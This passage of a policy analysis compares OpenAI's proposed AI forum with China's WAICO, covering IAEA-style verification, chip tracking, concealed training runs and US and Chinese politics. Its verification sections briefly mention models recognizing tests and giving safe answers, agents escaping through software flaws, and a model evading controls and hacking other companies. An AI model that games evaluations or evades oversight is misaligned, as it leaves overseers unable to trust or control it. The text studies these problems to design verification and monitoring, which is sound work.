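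If China joined on the terms OpenAI has described, it would take on duties and might get some useful information, but it would have no promise of chips or models. The terms would be better for China if the duties were truly mutual, and especially if China had a say in how the forum measured compliance.

### What the United States would get from WAICO

The United States could join WAICO under Article 10 or ask to observe. As a full member, it would have one vote and would presumably owe a high contribution because of its size. WAICO has no technology to offer that the United States lacks, and American officials would learn very little about Chinese laboratories through membership, since members do not have to open their laboratories for testing.

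American companies could gain more from US participation than the government would. Members plan to use the matching platform to find suppliers for public projects, and if American companies were on it, Chinese firms would find it harder to win contracts without competition. American engineers could also object to technical standards that suited only Chinese systems. These benefits would depend on whether members had to consider several bids, and on American sanctions, which already restrict sales to some members that would be looking for technology on the platform, including Cuba, Iran and Russia.

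For the United States, the political drawback of joining is the treaty's call for an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development. China could cite that phrase whenever the Commerce Department tightened a control, though it would not oblige Washington to license any particular chip. Xi already made a similar argument in his conference speech, when he called on countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". The chair's statement also calls for stable supply chains and fair participation in global competition by companies from all countries.

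Observer status would avoid most of this. An American observer could follow the standards work and talk to members without paying dues or accepting the treaty's purposes. It would have no vote, but one vote in a Council of 38 would change few outcomes. China would gain less from an American observer than from an American member, although the US presence would still help Beijing present the organization as global.

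### The place of companies

Companies cannot join WAICO, but they can donate money, supply projects and take part in open-source work. Governments hold all the votes. The chair's statement calls for company-led, market-driven innovation and says that open-source cooperation should "respect the independent choices of enterprises". This leaves companies free to stop publishing Chinese models that members rely on.

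The statement also asks leading AI companies to develop their systems prudently, build in safeguards and release frontier models safely. It is a conference document with no procedure for dealing with a company that ignores these requests. They would apply most obviously to American laboratories, but TNW noted that few major US technology firms appeared at the conference.

Altman's proposal gave companies a much larger role than WAICO did, since his forum would reward them as well as states. This would allow arrangements that WAICO's rules exclude. For example, a Chinese developer might offer to follow the forum's testing rules even though Beijing had refused to join. In principle it would then qualify for access, but American laboratories would be reluctant to give a close competitor models whose answers it could train on. Chinese authorities might also forbid the company to share its test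 results abroad.

If a government joined and one of its companies broke the rules, the forum would have to decide whether to cut off only that company or the whole country. Cutting off the country would give its government a strong incentive to discipline the company, but would also punish hospitals and schools that had done nothing wrong. Cutting off only the company would have little effect if it built its own models. The threat of losing access to American technology would also not deter an American laboratory that produces that technology.

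## Whether either body could check compliance

A forum could cut off those who break its rules only if it could detect violations. A body with no means of verification can still share advice, tests and warnings, and its leader has some influence over what they contain. But it cannot restrain a race, because each side would have to slow down on the other's word alone. If OpenAI paused a dangerous training run for three months while a Chinese developer secretly continued a similar one, OpenAI would lose three months of its lead and a dangerous model would still be built. Chinese developers have the same reason to doubt OpenAI.

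### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, start with a declaration. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. They declare what material they have and how their plants are laid out, and these declarations supply most of the information the agency uses.

Inspectors then do what the IAEA compares to auditing a bank. They check a plant's own records against the government's report, then make sure the material is there by counting and weighing items, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories in Austria. They also check that the plant matches the design on file.

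Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The IAEA says its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. They look for undeclared activity by wiping surfaces for dust, which can carry traces of plutonium or enriched uranium, and by studying satellite images. The agency reports its conclusions to its Board every year, and the Board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council.

About 275 inspectors form the core of the IAEA's safeguards system, which covers more than 1,300 sites. Of the 190 states under safeguards in 2024, the agency concluded for only 75 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

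Inspectors also need the host government's cooperation. North Korea expelled them in 2009, and outsiders now have to rely on satellite images, seismic data and airborne particles, according to Georgia Tech. In Iran, inspectors have had no access to the nuclear sites damaged in the attacks of June 2025. A year later the IAEA (2026) told its Board that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material there, meaning it no longer had the unbroken record that seals, cameras and visits provide. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the material inspectors could not verify includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

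If inspectors return to Iran, they can weigh any nuclear material they find. An AI model would be easier to hide, because a laboratory that finished a secret training run could copy the model and wipe the servers. Even a model as large as Kimi K3, compressed to 1.4 terabytes, would fit on one ordinary disk.

The IAEA is a poor precedent for inspecting the United States and China. As nuclear-weapon states, they choose which civilian facilities to offer for safeguards, and the agency does not check their arsenals. An AI body that copied this arrangement would inspect countries such as Brazil and Kenya thoroughly, but would inspect the United States and China, which build nearly all frontier models, only where they volunteered. An agreement on frontier AI would need something closer to the bilateral treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's weapons.

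### What would replace each step

Most of the IAEA's steps have a possible counterpart in AI, with chips taking the place of uranium.

| What the IAEA does | What an AI inspectorate might do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Collects declarations of material and plant designs | Collects declarations of chips, data centers and large training runs | Training records contain a company's most valuable secrets |
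| Compares accounts with the material present | Counts chips and compares their work with the declared jobs | A chip can be in the right place but doing an undeclared job |
| Puts seals and cameras on material and equipment | Puts tamper-evident cases and sensors on working servers | Engineers need to repair and rewire the servers |
| Takes samples and wipes surfaces for dust | Tests models and reruns parts of their training | Software leaves no dust, and a model may behave differently in a test |
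| Studies satellite images | Looks for large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | The outside of a data center does not show what it is computing |
| Refers violations to the Security Council | No agreed counterpart | The United States and China both have vetoes there |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organization RAND, chose chips for practical reasons. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms take up almost no space. Their plan covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, which leaves out most universities and small companies. Within that limit, an inspectorate would have to establish four things:

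- that developers really did the training and other work they declared
- that the resulting models have the properties the rules require
- that the declared data centers did no other large jobs
- that no large data centers are missing from the declarations

A government that wants to cheat has to evade only the weakest of these checks. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20 percent chance of finding a secret data center, it will build the data center. Adding a second method helps if it is independent of the first. Two such methods that each catch half of all violations would together catch three quarters.

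### Methods under study

A register of chips would help inspectors find secret data centers. Manufacturers could record each high-end chip as it left the factory, and inspectors could later visit a random sample to check that the chips were where their owners said. The register would also have to include all the chips already sold. Rivals would learn where the data centers were, which could help them choose military targets. Baker and colleagues think governments could tolerate this, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. China would also object because smugglers have brought some restricted American chips into the country, and declaring them would show Washington where its export controls had failed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists chip tracking among the projects that governments must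 start early.

Chips could also record their own use. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software, which could keep a log of the chip's work. Confidential Computing lets two parties combine encrypted data in a program both have examined. One side could supply a model and the other a set of tests, and the program would release only a signed result. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. If it worked perfectly, a rival would learn little more than "pass" or "fail", but a flaw could expose the model. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Each government would also have to trust chips designed by the other side's companies.

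Separate devices would avoid some of that distrust, because both sides could examine them and attach them to existing chips. A network tap would record the data passing between chips, and a power meter would show roughly how hard the chips were working. The tap would reveal much more to a rival than the meter unless a secure computer analyzed its recordings on site. Neither method is ready, because engineers still have to design or identify suitable taps and sensors, and researchers have to learn to tell one kind of job from another when the operator is trying to mislead them.

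Governments could send people into data centers much sooner. Inspectors could count servers, read meters and ask operators to repeat part of a training run to check that the result matched. But inspections are the method most likely to expose code, customers' data and the models themselves. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes a possible remedy in which a trusted AI system would examine the sensitive files, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. Both governments would have to believe that whoever trained that system had not secretly made it favor anyone.

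A joint or neutral evaluator could test models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. This is the most developed method, because safety institutes already run such tests. Britain's institute has piloted confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology. A rival would learn how capable the model was, and the developer might learn something about weapons from the questions. However, an evaluator cannot test a model it doesn't know exists, and a dishonest developer might recognize the test and have the model give safe answers.

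Whistleblowers could reveal almost any violation, including a secret data center, without new technology. If they reported to a small confidential office, they would also disclose little beyond the violation. Baker and colleagues consider such programs relatively ready but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill of May 2025, would strengthen protections for people who report risky AI activities, but an American law could do little for engineers in China. As AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report violations.

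Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect cheaters to be able to get around the chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes verification as probably feasible even at short notice, given enough political will, but says that most methods need years of research first. Both can be true because governments can use crude methods now. IFP expects that a reliable agreement today would need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centers. It is much easier to confirm that a data center is switched off than that it is running only permitted jobs.

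IFP counts barely 50 people in the world who work on technical verification, and it calls that count optimistic. The equipment is also expensive. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good test cluster perhaps tens of millions. IFP wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that would build such clusters and hold competitions on them. Teams would sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

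### Hiding a large training run

An agreement might require states to declare every training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job gets about 40 percent of that, or about 3.1 × 10^21 operations per chip in 90 days. Finishing a run at the threshold in that time would therefore take about 32,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw nearly 50 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 American homes.

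A government could hide this run in a secret data center, but the center would need a large building, a strong grid connection and 4,000 servers with eight chips each. Intelligence agencies would have a reasonable chance of noticing such a site. IFP expects them to do much of the checking if governments make a deal before better technology is ready, although an agency may be unwilling to show other countries how it found a site.

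The government could instead use part of a declared data center with 100,000 chips. Inspectors would estimate the total computing from power readings and compare it with the declared jobs. If their margin of error were 10 percent, they would notice a gap of 32 percent. The operator might then claim that the unexplained computing was used to answer customers' questions. To test that claim, inspectors would have to rerun some of the work or study the traffic between chips. Some newer training methods make this harder because a model generates huge numbers of answers and learns from the correct ones, and generating those answers looks much like ordinary use.

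Now suppose that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a model of the same ability by two thirds each year.

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed | H100 chips for a 90-day run | Share of a 100,000-chip data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 32% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 11% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.2% |

After one year the run is below the threshold, so a developer could train an equally capable model without declaring it or breaking any rule. If governments lowered the threshold to keep up, inspectors would have to look for smaller runs, and by the second year this run would be well within their margin of error. By the third year it would need only 150 servers and less than two megawatts, which is much easier to hide. Faster chips would reduce those numbers further, and a developer could split the run among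 several sites.

Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot permanently stop a given capability from spreading. They would use it to watch the newest models, which still need far more chips, so that governments could prepare defenses before others caught up. In the example, inspectors might gain a year or two. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production or large experiments on new algorithms, but Baker and colleagues describe this as costly.

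### What linked institutes and WAICO could check

If governments linked their safety institutes as OpenAI suggested, they would have shared tests. Those tests would help with only one of the four checks, whether a model has the required properties, and only for models that developers handed over. OpenAI's September standards would not let Britain's institute enter an American data center or ask for a list of its chips. Altman told the Security Council that common standards would help countries verify compliance, but a standard for measuring one model doesn't show whether the developer has trained another. The body he and Pachocki described in June, which could slow development, would need all four checks.

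The tests are also incomplete. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed ways to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of human control, and that OpenAI's June blueprint would have CAISI develop these measures with the companies it was measuring. Without China, the network would have no access to unpublished Chinese models. Its members could download and test the published ones without Beijing's permission, but would learn little about how the developers had trained them or what they were training next.

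WAICO has even fewer means of checking compliance. The treaty, as Magliveras describes it, contains no power of inspection, no duty to declare chips or models, and no penalty for ignoring a common rule. The clearest obligation he discusses is that a member that leaves still owes its unpaid contributions. If the Council adopted the binding rules he thinks possible, members would have to trust one another to follow them.

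China has supported monitoring in more general terms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that the chair's statement from the July conference called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks, emergency response and international mechanisms for managing crises. But the treaty does not give WAICO any of these tasks.

Neither organization therefore brings together the people who can test frontier models and the two governments whose companies build them. IFP recommends that safety institutes develop verification technology together, and that the US use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. The second follows the Cold War practice of rivals checking each other, and would not require either country to join the other's organization.

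### Standards and incident reports without enforcement

Supporters of either organization can reply that governments cooperate usefully on many things without inspectors, and that training and shared standards have their own influence, as Caster argued in the CEIAS collection. This reply works well for accidents. If a laboratory learns that a rival's agents escaped through a particular software flaw, it will want to fix the same flaw in its own systems, and it benefits from the fix whether or not the rival follows any rules.

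Stopping a dangerous training run is different, because a developer that paused alone would fall behind its competitors without removing the danger. Without verification, a common standard on when to stop would therefore be least reliable for the most dangerous training runs.

Incident reporting can work without enforcement when people outside the laboratory can see the damage. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company may well notice, so the developer gains little by keeping quiet. But if a model evades its controls and never leaves the laboratory, only the developer may know, and a report would embarrass it and reveal to competitors how capable the model is. According to IFP, two binding state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would not have required OpenAI to disclose that a model it was using internally had reached the open internet and hacked other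 companies. A voluntary international standard would probably miss more such cases, and so could the incident channel between the United States and China.

Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, even within one country. This supports part of the reply, since inspectors cannot enforce a rule until governments have defined it. Both OpenAI's linked institutes and WAICO could help write definitions.

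Governments could also start with claims that are easier to prove. A developer can show that it ran a particular safety test on a particular model without proving that it trained nothing else. With better versions of the technology in Britain's pilot, an American and a Chinese laboratory could check each other's test results without handing over their models. Either could still secretly train other models, but each would know that the other's published safety results were real.

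## Whether Washington would accept either design

The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. In 2026 it grew more worried about frontier models and began reviewing some before release, but it kept that work in its own agencies and did not endorse an international body. It could probably accept the technical standards OpenAI proposed in September, because American officials already do similar work with other countries' safety institutes. Admitting China to a US-led body would require a change of policy, and joining WAICO would require a much larger one.

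### The official position, 2025 to early 2026

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticized excessive regulation and warned governments against relying on technology from authoritarian states. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, with a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It complained that organizations such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 had promoted burdensome rules, and that Chinese companies had tried to influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in these bodies to argue for innovation and American values, but did not tell them to found a new one.

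Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes opposition to Chinese influence as a recurring theme of the US AI Action Plan. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomes that aim but finds the plan's tone towards partners somewhat antagonistic, because it treats them largely as customers or obstacles. That tone is an awkward start for a voluntary forum led by Washington, since members could ignore the forum.

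Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took the policy further at the UN Security Council in September 2025. He rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Yet the day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons using an AI verification system. Trump was evidently willing to consider international enforcement for one kind of weapon, at least if the United States led it.

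On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, 31 of them UN bodies. The list included the UN climate convention and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries defend themselves against cyberattacks. He kept the United States in the IAEA, the main model for OpenAI's proposal.

In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the UN's scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel assesses evidence and cannot regulate anyone, so American objections extend beyond bodies that could restrain companies. A week later in New Delhi, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and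 Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative, which in practice would mean allies running American technology under their own control.

### What moved in 2026

Anthropic's warning about the cyber risk from its Mythos model shook up White House policymaking that spring, according to Claims Journal. Before Trump flew to Beijing in May, officials said they would explore a regular channel for discussing AI with China.

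On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on testing. Developers can voluntarily submit "covered frontier models" to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The administration did not present the order as a change of direction. The White House fact sheet on it, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among Trump's achievements. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Mythos and Fable, so the administration was willing to restrain an American model, provided that it made the decision itself.

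The framework for the voluntary reviews is confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. The administration was still refusing in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Other countries cannot match their own reviews to criteria they have never seen, so this secrecy would hinder even OpenAI's modest September plan.

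On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins", as ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details.

Ten days later Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council for international safeguards. Kratsios told the same meeting that worries about controlling AI did not justify a pause or a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He instead offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his country would seek a single set of global standards when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The United States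 and China both belong to the G20, so American officials will then have to respond to a concrete plan with Chinese officials present.

Trump was blunter after his September summit with Xi, saying, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). The White House had announced the incident channel the day before, so he was not refusing all contact. Gold (2026) noted in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position.

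On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the pact "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court, and Amodei called it only "a start". Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

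The accord's reported terms concern the companies' own controls. The accord also mentions possible future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for a tougher federal system but does not promise an international one. The June order is also domestic. Neither document endorses an international body, and the officials who spoke about such bodies that year opposed them.

The accord could still help OpenAI's September plan indirectly. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. If those standards included a way to measure recursive self-improvement or grade incidents, CAISI could offer that method to its foreign partners without asking Washington to accept anyone else's rules.

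The White House did not immediately comment when Lehane suggested a global body in May. Kratsios made his Security Council statement two days after OpenAI's September post, and it can be read as a reply, although he spoke of global structures in general. His statement would also rule out joining WAICO.

### Consent and money from Congress

A president could join an AI body through several legal routes, and the choice would depend mostly on how much the body could require of its members.

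| Route | Who must agree | Precedent | AI design it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two thirds of senators present | IAEA statute, 1957 | Body that could order a slowdown |
| Ordinary law | President and both houses of Congress | IMF membership, 1945 | WAICO, or a forum with dues |
| Executive agreement | President | Paris climate agreement, 2016 | Forum with few binding duties |
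| Non-binding arrangement | The agencies involved | Network of safety institutes, 2024 | OpenAI's September standards |

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. Since the 1960s, neither party has held the 67 seats needed to approve one alone. In December 2012, the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favor of the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short of the two thirds required. The convention largely followed existing American law, but opponents argued that it threatened US sovereignty. Opponents of a treaty that let foreigners delay an American training run would have a far stronger sovereignty argument.

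The Senate approved the IAEA statute by 67 votes to 19, on the condition that the United States would leave if other members adopted an amendment the Senate had refused. Senators would probably want a similar condition before joining an AI body, especially one whose rules had to change as quickly as AI models do.

Ordinary legislation needs fewer votes, though ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60. Bipartisan Senate talks on domestic AI regulation had stalled by late September, KSL reports, and Senator Ted Cruz hoped to resume them after the November elections. The delay also matters for OpenAI's international plans. *Keeping America out in front on AI*, a newsletter OpenAI published in August, still made those plans depend on Congress acting first.

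A president can avoid Congress with an executive agreement, but the next president can cancel it just as easily. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Trump left, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Senate approval also offers limited protection. The Senate consented to the UN climate convention in 1992, but Trump ordered withdrawal from it without asking senators.

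Congress also controls the money. When UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, American laws from the 1990s forced the Obama administration to stop paying US dues, which made up more than a fifth of UNESCO's budget. Under WAICO, Congress would have to approve regular payments to an organization based in Shanghai, while OpenAI's standards would mainly require a larger budget for CAISI.

Since 2011 Congress has used the budget to bar NASA and the White House science office, which Kratsios now runs, from cooperating bilaterally with China without special authorization. This restriction, the Wolf Amendment, is part of the annual spending legislation that also funds NIST, CAISI's parent agency. It covers only bilateral work, so a body with many members could fall outside it. But a hostile Congress could write a broader version for CAISI in a single paragraph.

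Public opinion is a smaller obstacle to regulation than Congress. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good. Voters who want a slowdown may still distrust a body that includes China. House Speaker Mike Johnson appealed to that distrust on 28 September, when he rejected a moratorium because "we'll lose the race to China".

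### The American argument over including China

Lehane argued in May that AI partly "transcends" ordinary trade disputes. A dangerous model could harm Americans wherever it was trained, so rules that bind only American laboratories leave part of the danger in place. At the Security Council, Amodei similarly urged countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, published in the newsletter Nonzero, had already criticized Kratsios's 2025 statement and described effective global governance as almost impossibly remote while one of the two AI superpowers rejected the whole idea.

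Supporters of a joint body can also reply to Johnson that if American limits are dangerous because China would not follow them, an agreement limiting both countries would make domestic regulation safer for American companies. That argument depends on verifying China's compliance, and the available methods are still unreliable.

Trump's main objection is that the leading country should not share. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the summit. On 29 September he added that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have partly supported his argument by complaining that Chinese developers use the outputs of American models to build cheap rivals. Detailed test reports might also help those developers.

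This objection is much stronger against joint research than against shared definitions of an incident, because two governments can agree on what counts as a serious break-in without disclosing how either country's models work. It is also stronger against a pause, because the United States would give up more than China if both agreed to stop and only China cheated. But leading in AI does not by itself prevent an accident in an American laboratory. Trump suggested in Ireland that winning would help deal with AI's risks, but he did not say how.

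The two camps also disagree about when Washington would have the most bargaining power. Waiting is reasonable for those who expect the American lead to last, but anyone who expects China to catch up should prefer to negotiate now, while American companies still have the better models and China still wants American chips. A third group would start with democracies and perhaps admit China later. The Atlantic Council's support for countering China in international bodies fits that approach better than it fits Lehane's.

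OpenAI has weakened its case for including China. In the August newsletter, it described China as America's biggest strategic competitor and presented national standards as a way to extend the American lead. A White House official who accepted that reasoning would have little reason to offer China a seat.

### OpenAI's proposal

Washington would give up very little by adopting the September version, which puts CAISI in charge and leaves out China. The work would resemble what CAISI already does in the international network, which the Trump administration stayed in. Officials could describe the arrangement as American leadership on technical standards and avoid the term "global governance".

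Shared standards and testing would have some drawbacks for the United States. If France or South Korea wrote a shared standard into its law, American companies operating there would have to follow it, and CAISI has orders to protect them from burdensome foreign rules. Foreign institutes might also find faults in American models that the companies would rather keep private. The United States could limit both problems by writing the first drafts and controlling which models its partners tested, although too much control would give the partners little reason to take part.

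This version would work only if the administration published its review criteria and Congress gave CAISI more money and staff. A permanent director would help. None of this requires Trump to change his mind about China or the UN, so he could approve this version during his current term.

The May version would require that change. American officials would have to work regularly with Chinese officials, share at least some information about American laboratories, and accept that Chinese representatives could object to American drafts. The president could begin this work without Senate approval if the body had no binding powers. Trump's statements in late September make that unlikely before his term ends in January 2029, unless an incident changes his view.

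An incident might not push him in that direction, though. Concern over Mythos led Washington to take more control itself, first through the voluntary reviews and then through the June cutoff. A successful exchange of warnings with China might do more than another frightening model to persuade the administration that it can cooperate without giving up its lead.

Trump almost certainly wouldn't accept the body that Altman and Pachocki described in June, which would be able to slow frontier development. He said in September that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". A later president would still need a law or treaty to give such a body real authority over American companies. Getting 67 senators to approve a treaty would probably take reliable verification, a Chinese commitment to identical limits, and an American right to leave quickly if China cheated.

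### WAICO

WAICO's legal duties amount to little more than annual dues, so they would bind the United States much less than those of an organization that could slow down a laboratory. But joining WAICO would be much harder to defend politically, because China founded and hosts it and the administration has made countering Chinese influence in international bodies official policy. Members of Congress would ask why they should fund it, and the administration would have no good answer while WAICO has no role in testing the models that worry them.

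American participation would be easier to defend if WAICO's members created a serious working group on frontier safety and Chinese laboratories gave it useful information. Congress would also want assurance that American dues would not fund projects in countries under American sanctions. A future administration could attend as an observer to see whether these conditions were met before asking Congress for anything. It could send technical staff from NIST instead of a cabinet secretary to avoid giving Beijing an occasion for ceremony.

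## Whether Beijing would accept a body led by the United States

China's stated principles would rule out most versions of OpenAI's proposal. Beijing wants every state to have an equal say in governing AI and the UN to be the main channel, and it objects to small groups of countries writing rules for everyone else. But it has applied these principles flexibly, both in organizations it joined late and in those it founded, so its record is a better guide than its speeches to what it might accept.

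### Equality, the UN and "exclusive governing clubs"

In the July 2025 speech proposing WAICO, Premier Li Qiang said "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" threatened to make AI an "exclusive game", according to Parwaz Radio's *China’s Premier takes aim at AI ‘Monopoly’ as US effort quickens*. He also called global AI governance "still fragmented" and wanted a broadly agreed framework as soon as possible, according to the Luxembourg news site Chronicle.lu.

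China's State Council Information Office published the fullest official statement of the principles in *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), the white paper that Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented in June. In it, the government puts sovereign equality first and says that a "select few developed nations" cannot dominate global governance. It tells major countries not to impose their own rules on others and predicts the decline of "exclusive governing clubs". On AI, it asks for openness, shared outcomes and equal rights, with the UN in a central role.

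The white paper also describes "a certain major power", which can only be the United States, that has left international organizations, cut their funding and paralyzed the WTO's system for settling disputes. Beijing therefore has a practical objection as well as one of principle. The next American president might abandon a body that this one founded.

In his July speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asked countries to coordinate their "AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards", almost exactly the wording of one of WAICO's functions. He referred to the UN's "important role", a weaker phrase than "main channel", which Chinese officials used before and afterwards. The weaker phrase suited a speech announcing an organization outside the UN.

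OpenAI's September plan conflicts with all of these principles. Eleven countries would write the standards, an American agency, CAISI, would coordinate them, and the UN would have no part. Two months earlier, Yao Xu and his team at Fudan University in Shanghai had argued in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) against "a closed rule system defined by a small number of countries". They also thought that Britain and the United States had renamed their safety institutes because they were moving from guardrails towards technical standards and the risks of international competition. Chinese experts who see CAISI this way will not regard it as a neutral coordinator.

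Beijing does not apply its principles strictly to itself. It defends the UN system, in which China is one of five states with a Security Council veto. In 2025 it led the creation of the International Organization for Mediation, a separate treaty body in Hong Kong, and a year later it did the same with WAICO. Judging by these choices, China can accept unequal institutions and institutions outside the UN, provided that it does not rank below the United States and helps set the rules.

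### No direct reply to OpenAI

No official Chinese reply to OpenAI's proposal has come to light, either to the May version, which might have included China, or to the September version, which left it out. Nor has any published assessment by a Chinese expert. Foreign Ministry spokespeople commented on related subjects, and readers could easily mistake some of these comments for replies.

On 5 June, three days after OpenAI's blueprint, spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "should not be owned by major countries", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). She was responding to Western coverage of the US–China rivalry.

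Her colleague Guo Jiakun used harsher language on 14 September, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for a slowdown. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that he said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. Amodei had also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security, so Guo may have been objecting more to fear of China than to fear of AI.

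Guo's answer the next day supports that reading. Asked again about the calls for a slowdown, he said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he added that no single country or enterprise could develop effective solutions on its own. That remark is the closest thing to a Chinese answer to OpenAI, a company that wants the United States to lead, but Guo made it six days before OpenAI published its September plan.

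The day after OpenAI published its proposal, a reporter asked Guo about AI governance and possible talks between the two presidents. He said China had stated its position repeatedly and called for open, inclusive development, according to China Daily's *China calls for open, inclusive AI development for good* (2026). The article does not mention OpenAI.

Beijing had little reason to respond to OpenAI's proposal. Governments seldom respond to a foreign company's idea unless that company's own government has adopted it. A reply would also have forced China to either turn down a possible seat or endorse American leadership before Washington had offered anything.

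### Chips and computing power

American chip controls are China's main grievance, and Xi's complaint about "overstretching the national security concept" was aimed at them. The controls have also pushed China to develop its own technology, according to Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026).

The controls would also affect how China judged any limit on AI development. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. If an international body froze each country's computing power at today's level, the United States would keep about five times as much as China.

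A ceiling on what models could do would have the opposite effect, because American developers would have to stop when they reached it while Chinese developers could keep working until they caught up. Beijing would therefore have reason to refuse a freeze but consider a ceiling, and Washington would have reason to prefer a freeze. Altman and Pachocki did not say in June which kind of limit they had in mind.

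### Accusations of copying

OpenAI and Anthropic complain that Chinese developers use the outputs of American models to build cheap rivals with "fewer guardrails", according to a report carried by The Edge Singapore. In this technique, called distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The complaint is partly commercial and partly about safety, because the new model may acquire the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards.

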